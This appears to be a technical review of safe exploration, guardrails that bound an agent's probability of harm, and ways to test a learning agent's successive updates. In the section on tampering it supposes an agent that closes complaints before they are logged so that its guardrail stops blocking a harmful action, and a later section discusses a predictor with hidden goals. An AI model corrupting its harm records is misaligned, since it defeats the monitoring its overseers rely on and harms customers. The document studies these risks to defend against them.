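In a simulated media streaming service, Safe PSRL had to keep a device's buffer from running empty while using a faster connection for at most five of every ten steps on average. A few of the first policies broke this limit because the penalty starts at zero. The method soon corrected this, and the net violation was negative for almost all of the 400,000 episodes. Safe PSRL also earned much more reward than DOPE, a method that starts from a known safe policy.

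The theory offers little assurance for a run of this length. In the proof, the first 80H³S²A/(τ − c₀)² episodes are a starting phase, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, τ the limit and c₀ the known achievable cost. With the experiment's values, this phase lasts about 1.2 million episodes, three times as long as the whole run. Kalagarla and colleagues also reduced the tightening to a twentieth of the theoretical amount to keep the method from being too cautious. The good result is therefore evidence only about this simulation and does not confirm the bound.

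| Method | Guarantee on risk | What it needs at the start |
|---|---|---|
| TS-ASC | None proved | A current policy for comparison |
| Quantile method of Chen and colleagues | Expected uses of unsafe actions grow logarithmically | A fixed limit |
| Safe linear Thompson sampling | No action exceeds the limit, with high probability | A fixed limit, a safe action and linear risk |
| S-COLTS | No action exceeds the limit, with high probability | A fixed limit, a safe action with some margin and linear risk |
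| E-COLTS and R-COLTS | Total excess grows roughly with the square root of time, with high probability | A fixed limit, linear risk and the existence of an acceptable action |
| Safe PSRL | Expected net violation stays below a constant | A fixed limit, a prior and a known achievable cost |

### Using the log to decide when to explore

A developer can also use offline evaluation to control an online learner. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, present SEA, a method in which a trusted baseline policy serves users at first. The learner trains a new policy on the baseline's log, using importance weights. After each interaction, SEA computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's average reward and an upper confidence bound on the current policy's. It switches to the new policy only if the lower bound is at least as high as the upper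 one. The new policy then collects its own data, and the process continues.

"Safe" here means no worse than the baseline, so the developer must know that the baseline is acceptable. The proof limits SEA's chance of deploying a worse policy at any one time to 10% at the setting used in the experiments. The chance of at least one error over thousands of checks can be much higher. The proof also relies on a bound for policies chosen independently of the data, but SEA trains and tests each policy on the same log.

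Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on text classification and on ranking search results with simulated clicks. SEA never performed worse than the baseline, but when the clicks were almost random, it did not deploy a new ranking policy on any of the three datasets. This avoided a loss on one dataset, where an ordinary online learner's ranking score fell from the baseline's 0.64 to 0.60. On the other two, the online learner improved the score from 0.32 to 0.40 and from 0.69 to 0.72, and SEA missed these gains.

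The experiments also included a version that compared the two estimates without confidence bounds. It often deployed new policies sooner than the version with bounds, and neither version fell below the baseline. The experiments therefore include no case in which the bounds prevented harm, although the bounds may still matter when a bad policy looks good by chance.

For rare harms, SEA would probably keep the baseline for a very long time. In the worked example, 10,000 logged rounds weren't enough for a policy of always choosing A to pass the empirical Bernstein test, and SEA's requirement that the two intervals not overlap is stricter. How the developer scores harm also matters, because importance sampling counts actions missing from the log as zero. If the developer gives each harmless outcome a reward of 1, a policy that uses untested actions gets a low estimate and SEA keeps the baseline.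 If the developer instead counts harms and looks for a low total, the same policy looks safer than it is.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The methods so far let an agent recover from a mistake and use what it learned in the next round. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that may face traps, situations they can't escape. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other.

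An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets this standard if it looks only a limited distance ahead. A posterior sampling agent meets a weaker version, in which the average shortfall over time goes to zero.

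Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets the strong standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point where it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability to act before it had no way to destroy itself. They assume that the environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever. The argument has three steps:

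1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximum reward forever if the agent tries that course once more.
2. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop trying. It therefore tries every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising.
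3. If one of these courses has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero.

With ε = 1%, for example, an agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 attempts. A similar theorem covers agents that meet the weaker standard, including the posterior sampling agent. For these agents, the opportunity for destruction may still arise, but not in a steady share of rounds.

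The theorem gives no timescale, so it can't be used to estimate the risk in an agent's first year of use. It also concerns agents that treat every computable environment as possible, whereas a simple bandit method assumes that each action has a fixed harm rate. A related problem can still arise in bandits. Under Chen and colleagues' method, the number of times the agent uses a rewarding but unsafe action grows slowly but without limit. If each use had the same small chance of causing a permanent disaster, the disaster would eventually happen.

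One response to the risk of exploring is to give up the guarantee of eventually finding the best policy. Cohen and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs, may stop exploring when it no longer expects exploration to be worthwhile. In their example, a familiar action always pays 0.5. An untested action has a 50% chance of never paying anything. Otherwise it pays 1 from some unknown step onwards, and there is a 25% chance that it does so from the start. Trying the new action once at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to about 1%. The value of another attempt is then at most about 0.46, so the agent stops. It may therefore miss a better action, and whether it stops early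 enough to avoid a trap depends on its prior.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose the action whenever it explores. The mentor could be a person or an existing system the developer trusts. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. In the long run, its performance at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

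This guarantee concerns reward, and safety during exploration depends on the mentor not causing the harm in question. For the customer-service agent, the mentor could be an experienced member of staff who takes over unfamiliar requests. Cohen and colleagues think it would be better for a mentor who can recognise dangerous actions to block them as they arise, because this interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and so might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed one.

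## Can a bound on harm stay valid while the agent learns?

A guardrail can block dangerous actions in place of the mentor. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for checking each action this way because tests before release are only spot checks.

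An estimate of harm from a learning agent has to stay reliable while the agent's policy changes and its own choices shape the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that an upper bound on harm can hold at every moment while an agent operates. The proof requires the truth to be among the hypotheses the guardrail considers, and a guardrail strict enough to satisfy the bound may block almost every action.

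### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

Bengio and his co-authors describe a committee of wise people whose theories about the world differ but fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of an action's risk, the majority can outweigh a correct member who expects harm. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the result can't be lower than the correct member's. Real hypotheses don't all fit the data equally well, so the guardrail considers only those that remain plausible.

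Suppose the developer of the customer-service agent considers three possible harm rates for C, the account-editing action, and at first treats them as equally likely. The agent then uses C 20 times without harm.

| Possible harm rate of C | Prior | Posterior after 20 harmless uses | Posterior × harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.3% | 53.4% | 0.27% |
| 2% | 33.3% | 39.4% | 0.79% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 7.2% | 0.72% |

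The average estimate, the sum of the last column, is about 1.8%, slightly below the true rate of 2%. The highest estimate is 10%. The bound therefore depends on whether a hypothesis with a posterior of 7.2% still counts as plausible.

### When observations are independent

When observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some number of observations N, the harm probability under that hypothesis is at least as high as the true harm probability. This holds because the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulates and eventually exceeds the posterior of every other hypothesis. After that, another hypothesis can have a larger product only if it assigns a higher probability to harm.

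In the table, the 2% hypothesis has the largest product, so the bound is 2%, which is correct. But if the true rate were 10%, there would still be a 12% chance of 20 harmless uses, and the bound after them would again be 2%, a fifth of the true rate. This is consistent with the theorem, because N could be greater than 20. The theorem doesn't give the value of N, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the bound has started to hold.

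### When the agent's choices shape the data

The result for dependent data allows each observation to depend on everything that came before. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the hypotheses it keeps. The theorem is:

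if α < δ × (prior on the truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is at least the true harm probability at every time and for every action.

With three equally likely hypotheses and δ = 5%, α must be below 1.67%. If the developer sets α at 1.6%, the guardrail keeps the 10% hypothesis until the 37th harmless use of C, when the bound drops to 2%. If the true rate were 10%, there would be only a 2% chance of 37 harmless uses in a row. If the next use caused harm, the guardrail would restore the 10% hypothesis.

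The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. For example, suppose there are only two equally likely hypotheses, a true one with a harm rate of 2% and a false one with a harm rate of 10%.

1. W starts at 1 divided by the prior on the truth, which here is 2.
2. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies W by a ratio. The top is the observation's average probability under all the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors, and the bottom is its probability under the true one. A harm multiplies W by 6%/2%, or 3, and a harmless use multiplies it by 94%/98%, or about 0.96.
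3. Harm occurs at the true rate of 2%, so the expected value of W after the next use is 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 1.918 = 2, the same as before. In general, W never rises in expectation. A process with this property is a supermartingale.
4. Ville's inequality, which also underlies confidence sequences, then implies that W has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
5. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the truth never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that, the guardrail always keeps the true hypothesis, and the bound can't be below the true harm probability.

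The argument works however the agent chooses its actions, so learning doesn't invalidate it. It also limits cumulative risk. Suppose the guardrail permits an action only if the bound is at most L, and blocking an action does no harm. The probability that the bound ever fails is at most δ, and while it holds, each permitted action has a risk of at most L. The cumulative risk over N actions is therefore at most δ + N × L. Keeping N × L to 5% over ten million actions would require L to be at most one in 200 million.

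### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, and the agent at first treats them as equally likely. It favours arms with high expected rewards but chooses partly at random.

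If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which models a conflict between profit and safety.

The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a δ of 5% requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α that low, the guardrail keeps all 1,024 hypotheses at the first step, including the most cautious one, in which every feature adds to the reward. The experiment sets the explosion threshold at the expected mean reward of the best arm, about 4.1. An arm with five features then has about an 81% chance of causing an explosion under the most cautious hypothesis, compared with an average of about 14% across all the hypotheses. With a limit of 10%, the guardrail would permit only arms with two features or fewer. About 57%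 of episodes have no such arm, so they would end before the agent acted.

The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with different limits and values of α. One is given the true hidden list, and another averages the harm probability over all hypotheses.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at low limits, high at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with averaging |
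| Averaging | Zero at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Dependent-data bound, α near 0 | Low | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
| Dependent-data bound, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Dependent-data bound, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths start to reduce it at a limit of 10% |
| Independent-data bound | Low | Low |

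In this experiment, the theorem provides no guarantee once α reaches 1/1,024 (about 0.001), so it does not cover the larger values that let the agent earn more.

A separate test measured how often the dependent-data bound held when the agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or explosions to stop it. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires, but this high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 50%, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that probability. A developer who judged a guardrail by how often its bound held overall could therefore approve one that usually fails on the most dangerous actions.

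### Risk over a whole task

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a limit of 10%, because the limit applies to each action separately. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

*G-CARB* (2026) describes a guardrail that limits expected harm over a whole episode. This is necessary when harm depends on a combination of steps, such as reading a private file and later sending its contents to someone outside. The guardrail can also block a lot of harmless work. Suppose an outgoing message would leak data in a share p of episodes, and the guardrail can't distinguish those episodes from harmless ones. If it allows the message with probability q, the probability of a leak is pq. When p is 10%, keeping this within a 1%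 limit means blocking at least 90% of the harmless messages too.

A guardrail can also change what the agent tries next. An agent that can't send a file might paste its contents into a message. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that developers can calibrate a guardrail on past data and certify its error rate, as long as the agent's proposed actions don't change in response to the guardrail. The certified guardrail may be one that blocks everything. If blocking does change later proposals, records from an agent without a guardrail may not show how the agent and guardrail will behave together. The dependent-data bound allows for these reactions only if the true hypothesis describes their effects correctly.

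### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

If the developer's hypotheses for C had been 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, the bound could never have exceeded 1%, however many customers C harmed. The bound can also be too low if every hypothesis treats C's harm rate as fixed while fraudsters are discovering that the agent edits accounts on request. The developer could add hypotheses in which fraud grows at different rates with the number of edits. But spreading belief over more hypotheses leaves a smaller prior for the true one, which requires a smaller α and makes the guardrail more cautious.

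More data doesn't necessarily help. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin, but the prior gives weight to only two hypotheses: that the coin is biased towards heads, or that it is equally biased towards tails. The difference between the number of heads and tails drifts back and forth, so the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other.

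*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on an online forum, argues that nobody can check this condition independently of the guarantee. For a system used in many settings, checking it would mean confirming that the system's model of the world is good enough to predict harm, and a developer who could confirm that would gain little from the guarantee.

Bengio has since led follow-up work at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the condition and defend it by allowing hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code. They argue that every known scientific model can be expressed this way. This is a good reason to think the true hypothesis has some prior weight, but α depends on how much. Their prior strongly favours short descriptions.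 If it halved with every additional bit, a true hypothesis that took 100 bits to describe would have a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a δ of 5% would require α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³².

*CIVeX* (2026) uses a similar worst-case rule for language-model agents and needs a similar assumption. Its hypotheses are causal graphs, diagrams of what affects what. The agent executes an action only if a lower confidence bound on the action's benefit is at least zero under every candidate graph. If the true graph is among the candidates, and some further assumptions hold, the probability that the agent executes a harmful action is at most α. This probability is a share of all proposals, including those the check rejects, so if α is 5% and the agent executes a tenth of the proposals, up to half of the executed actions could be harmful.

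### Tampering with the record of harm

The bound also depends on a correct record of harm. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in that one predicts when harm *occurs* and the other predicts when the system *records* harm. While the recording works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

If the customer-service agent found a way to close complaints before anyone logged them, the records would start to support the wrong hypothesis. If C still harmed 2% of customers but the log showed no harm, 200 uses would multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis about recorded harm by about 57. The guardrail could then discard the hypothesis about actual harm and permit C freely.

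Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first act of tampering. Until the recording fails, a guardrail with a small enough α will very probably keep both hypotheses. If the hypothesis about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the attempt. This works only if the hypothesis recognises the method of tampering used, and only before the first recording failure. If a software fault has already corrupted the log, the guardrail may be relying on misleading evidence before the agent attempts any tampering.

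### Agents that assume the worst

An agent can avoid some dangerous trial and error by asking for help, as the Mentee agent does, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) recommends a supervisor for this purpose in high-stakes settings. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with an agent that plans for the worst case. At each step, the agent does the following:

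1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its beliefs.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and works out what the mentor would earn if both were true. If this exceeds the worst-case reward by a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

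Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For such an event E, the probability that the agent never causes it first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior on the true model. The quantity c comes from an imaginary copy of the true model in which reward drops to zero forever once E happens, and it is the copy's prior divided by w. Before E happens, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the truth. The agent therefore keeps the copy among its models if β is high enough, and causing E then has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor. The proof that the posterior on the truth stays high enough uses the same martingale argument as the harm bound.

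The developer doesn't have to define E or know how to recognise it, whereas a guardrail needs some definition of harm. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1/1,024 and c is 1/10, limiting the probability of failure to 5% requires β to be about 99.9995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor lead for a long time before the agent acts alone, so that the evidence raises the agent's belief in the true model.

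The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. The customer-service log already contains harms from C, so the theorem wouldn't apply to more of them. It could cover something that has never happened, such as exposing every customer's data at once. The agent can't tell bad new events from good ones, so it avoids both unless the mentor introduces them. Like Mentee, it still performs at least as well as its mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often.

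Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could also make their guardrail less cautious. They leave open how much such a guardrail would limit the agent.

### From exact beliefs to a trained predictor

A computer can exactly update the probabilities of 1,024 hypotheses, but not of every possible explanation of the world. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors quickly. The guardrail would still have to search for the most cautious plausible hypothesis before each action, which they consider much harder than estimating the posterior. They also leave open how to use partial explanations instead of complete theories, and how to turn a written description of harm into an event with a probability.

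Errors in the estimates are a particular problem when the agent is learning, because an agent that learns from reward may find a profitable action whose risk the network underestimates and keep using it. Bengio expects the estimates to approach the exact posteriors as computing power grows, even with limited data. But convergence in the limit doesn't show how large a particular network's errors are.

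Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop this idea into the Scientist AI, a network that predicts the probability of statements about the world and can serve as a guardrail. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount. The prediction averages over hypotheses and adds a safety margin, so this guardrail is closer to the averaging one in the bandit experiment than to the bound based on the most cautious hypothesis. They acknowledge that limiting the risk of each answer doesn't automatically limit the risk of a whole deployment, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

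Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C_bad measures how much training can increase that share. Nobody can compute either number directly. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, serious harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to wrongly approve 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure depends heavily on it. If a single blind spot caused all the errors, the share could be as high as 1%.

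The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior, so it leaves out hazards that the data doesn't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on the predictor. The customer-service agent is more likely to underestimate C's risk by honest mistake than to have a hidden goal.

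The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and data from after deployment can enter only the dataset for a later training run. This is meant to avoid rewarding the predictor for its effects on the world. If the predictor served as a guardrail for an agent that learned every day, the agent would keep changing between the predictor's updates.

In principle, such a delay doesn't invalidate the dependent-data bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail keeps the true hypothesis in its set of plausible hypotheses at *every* time, so a month-old set still contains it. But the guardrail must still work out each hypothesis's current harm probability from everything that has happened since. A neural network would have to do this for actions chosen by a policy that didn't exist when the network's training ended.

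## What does a safe record say about an agent that has since changed?

Suppose the customer-service agent has handled 3,000 customers without harm. If its policy stayed the same throughout, the zero-harm bound puts its harm rate below about 0.1%. But if the agent updates after every 300 customers, ten different snapshots produced that record. The last of them handled only 300 customers, so the bound on its harm rate is only about 1%, and the snapshot that will serve the next customer has no record yet.

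Pooling all 3,000 interactions still gives a limit of about 0.1%, but this limit applies to the average harm rate of the ten snapshots. One of them could have had a rate of 1% if the other nine were harmless. To apply the record to the next snapshot, the developer needs either a reason to think it behaves like the old ones or a separate test of it.

### How much risk a small change can add

One approach is to limit how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. For a list of possible actions, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the old snapshot chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 90%, 8.9% and 1.1%, the distance is half of 0.1% + 0.1%, which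 is 0.1%, or 0.001.

A limit on this distance also limits the change in risk over a task with several steps:

1. Imagine running both snapshots in the same environment, with their random choices matched so that they pick the same action as often as possible. At each step, the chance that they pick different actions equals the distance between their action probabilities.
2. Until their first different choice, both snapshots see the same situations. If the distance is never more than ε, the chance that they diverge at some point in H steps is at most H × ε.
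3. If they never diverge, either both cause harm or neither does.

Therefore

|new risk − old risk| ≤ distance between whole interaction sequences ≤ H × ε.

With 50 steps and a distance of 0.001 at each, the risk could rise by up to 5 percentage points, which is 50 times a target of 0.1%. To keep the possible increase within 0.1 points, the snapshots could differ in at most one choice in 50,000. If the risk then rose by the full 0.1 points, the new snapshot would meet the target only if the old one had been harmless.

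The bound is this large because it allows for the worst case, in which every changed choice causes harm. If the change only moved 0.1% of choices from B to C, the true increase over 50 steps would be about 0.075 points. But the developer can use that smaller figure only if they already know C's harm rate. The allowances also add up, so ten such updates could raise the risk by up to 50 points.

A similar problem arises when the environment changes and the policy doesn't. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) bound how much a policy's total reward can change when the environment shifts slightly between episodes. The bound grows roughly with the square of the effective task length. They also give an example in which the reward changes by exactly the amount of the bound, so tightening it would require further assumptions.

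### Measuring disagreement on real traffic

A developer can measure the change directly by showing the new version the same inputs as the current one while only the current version acts. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) notes that two models that make the same decision get the same result, so their error rates can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. The developer can measure this share without judging which decisions are correct.

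If disagreement between the old and new versions is below the developer's tolerance, the update passes. Otherwise, people label a sample of the disagreements, and a confidence sequence determines whether the new version is worse. In tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labels. Updates that did need labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled inputs regardless of whether the models disagreed.

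For a task with several steps, the developer can count the conversations in which the new version would have chosen differently from the old one at any point. If the versions choose at random, both should use the same random numbers. If 3,000 conversations contain no disagreement, the new version's risk is at most about 0.1 percentage points higher than the old version's, with 95% confidence. Few useful updates would pass this test, because a useful update usually changes some of the agent's choices.

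In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) allow for intended changes by having the developer declare, before training, which inputs the update should affect. After training, the developer measures "leakage", the share of decisions on all other inputs that changed. In tests on language models answering mostly multiple-choice questions, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by ordinary updates for a subject or policy were on the declared inputs.

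Average accuracy can hide these changes. One medical update raised accuracy on non-medical questions by 1.1 percentage points but changed 9.9% of the answers, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. Training the new model to keep the old one's decisions on other inputs reduced leakage enough for many updates to pass a 5% limit. That limit is still far too loose to support a harm rate of 0.1%, because the changed decisions could include many new harms.

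The method also fails for open-ended chat, where Usama and Qadir found that no update passed. In their tests, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even when the model was unchanged. Balachandran likewise excludes open-ended answers that need a judge.

### Extrapolating a trend

If risk changes gradually, the developer can try to forecast it, because an average of past results lags behind the change. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) computes a separate off-policy estimate for each past episode, then fits a time-series model to those estimates to predict the next one.

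They tested this on a simulated car whose acceleration declined through wear. The forecast had a typical error of about 17 points of reward, compared with 68 for the plain average. It also roughly halved the error on marketing data from a website whose results changed a lot over time, but made little difference where results were stable. They acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee and that results can jump suddenly, for example when news coverage changes public opinion of a product.

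Chandak and colleagues add confidence intervals and a test for updates. Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Estimate how a new policy would have performed in each past episode, using importance weights.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it into the future.
3. Create many alternative histories by randomly reversing the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve. Refit the curve to each history to see how much the forecast varies.
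4. Do the same for the existing safe policy. Deploy the new policy only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the existing one.

In a simulated recommendation system where users' interests changed, SPIN deployed a worse policy in 4.7–6.6% of cases, against a target of 5%. A similar method that ignored change did so in 12–20%. It failed most often when change was slow, because faster change made its estimates noisier and so it kept the existing policy more often.

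SPIN assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve of a known general form, and that the agent's actions don't cause the environment to change. The intervals are also only approximate when data is limited. Both forecasting methods were designed for fixed policies in a changing world. A developer could instead fit a curve to a learning agent's own harm rate, but that rate isn't guaranteed to change smoothly as the agent learns. In the worked example, the harm rate is flat until the agent switches to C, so no curve fitted to the data from before the switch would predict the jump.

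SPIN also shares the bootstrap's weakness for rare harms: from a record with no harm, it would forecast zero risk with no uncertainty.

### Testing every update

An update gate is a test that each new snapshot must pass before it replaces the old one. It doesn't require the snapshots to be similar, but repeated testing gives unsafe updates more chances to pass. If 100 unsafe updates each face an independent test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

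The remedy is to divide one error allowance among all the tests. The chance of at least one wrong pass is no more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent. With 100 planned updates, each could have an allowance of 0.05%. If the number is unlimited, the developer can use a series of shrinking allowances with a finite sum, such as

allowance for update k = 5% / (k × (k + 1)), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

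These add up to 5% no matter how long the series runs. A stricter test needs more data. The table shows how many harm-free trials it takes to establish that a snapshot's harm rate is below 0.1%.

| Update | Error allowance | Harm-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,700 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 7,700 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 12,200 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 16,800 |

The number of trials grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The first 100 updates would need about a million trials in total, compared with 300,000 if each test kept a 5% error rate. So most of the difficulty comes from having to test every update. An agent that updates every 300 interactions would need more than ten times as many test interactions as real ones.

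*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that reduces the real-world testing needed for new policies. A developer trains each candidate policy in a simulator, then estimates its risk from the current policy's real interactions, using importance weights and a confidence sequence. The candidate acts in the real environment only after it passes. If it fails, the next candidate's test can reuse the same data.

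Dejavu also carries over a successful candidate's error allowance to the next test. This is valid because the guarantee concerns the chance of deploying *any* unsafe policy. If the successful candidate was safe, the test made no error and its allowance is still available. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors can't make it fail again. During an unbroken run of successes, the allowance for each test settles at about 65% of the total instead of shrinking towards zero.

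Tangri and Calliess prove that the chance of Dejavu ever deploying a policy above the cost limit stays within the total allowance, even if the simulator is inaccurate. In tests on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs each, Dejavu stayed within its 10% allowance every time. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved the policy. A third method, which learned directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit.

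The proof requires conditions that a learning agent may not meet. The developer can't use the test data to train or choose a candidate, so an agent that learns from live interactions would need to set some of them aside for testing. Interactions must be independent, and the environment must not change. The method also caps the importance weights. If a weight exceeds the cap, the estimated risk is too low and an unsafe candidate may pass. A developer can check for this by seeing whether the capped weights average 1.

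A gate also covers only the snapshots that the developer tests. If the agent updates its memory after every conversation, the developer must either test each update or switch off learning between tests.

### Small losses that add up

If a gate lets each version be slightly worse than the last, an agent can keep getting worse over many versions even if every test result is correct. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", which happens when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one.

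In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated repeated updates to a program that diagnoses a disease. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version passed if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped with each update. Every two updates therefore lowered both by 1.25 points.

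When the gate compared each version only with the previous one, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Comparing each version with all earlier approved versions controlled the decline. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests comparing every release with one fixed reference, or capping total losses. An absolute limit on the harm rate also works, because it is the same for every snapshot.

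Feng, Emerson and Simon limit bad approvals only within a moving window, which covers the last 15 time points in their simulations. With an unlimited window, the gate would gradually use up its error allowance, without recovering any, until it could approve almost nothing. A short window lets the developer keep updating the agent, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the agent's whole lifetime. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 follow-up, notes that this kind of error control also requires the data to come from the same distribution throughout.

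### Wearing out a test set

Collecting fresh test data for every update is expensive, so developers often reuse the same test set. If a developer keeps the changes that pass and drops those that fail, later versions can come to fit chance features of that set, even if nobody trains on it directly.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 times to pass a gate that used a test set of 100 records. The original model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each version passed, but the gate still approved at least one inferior version in 75% of runs. By the end, the model's score appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 on the tests, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

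A correction has to cover every version the developer might have tested after a different set of results. With 50 pass-or-fail tests, there are 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible versions, or about 10¹⁵. Suppose a snapshot passes if it causes no harm in any test case, and the developer wants to show that the harm rate is below 0.1%. Dividing a 5% error allowance among all the possible versions would take about 37,600 cases, compared with 3,000 for a single test and 345,000 for 50 fresh test sets.

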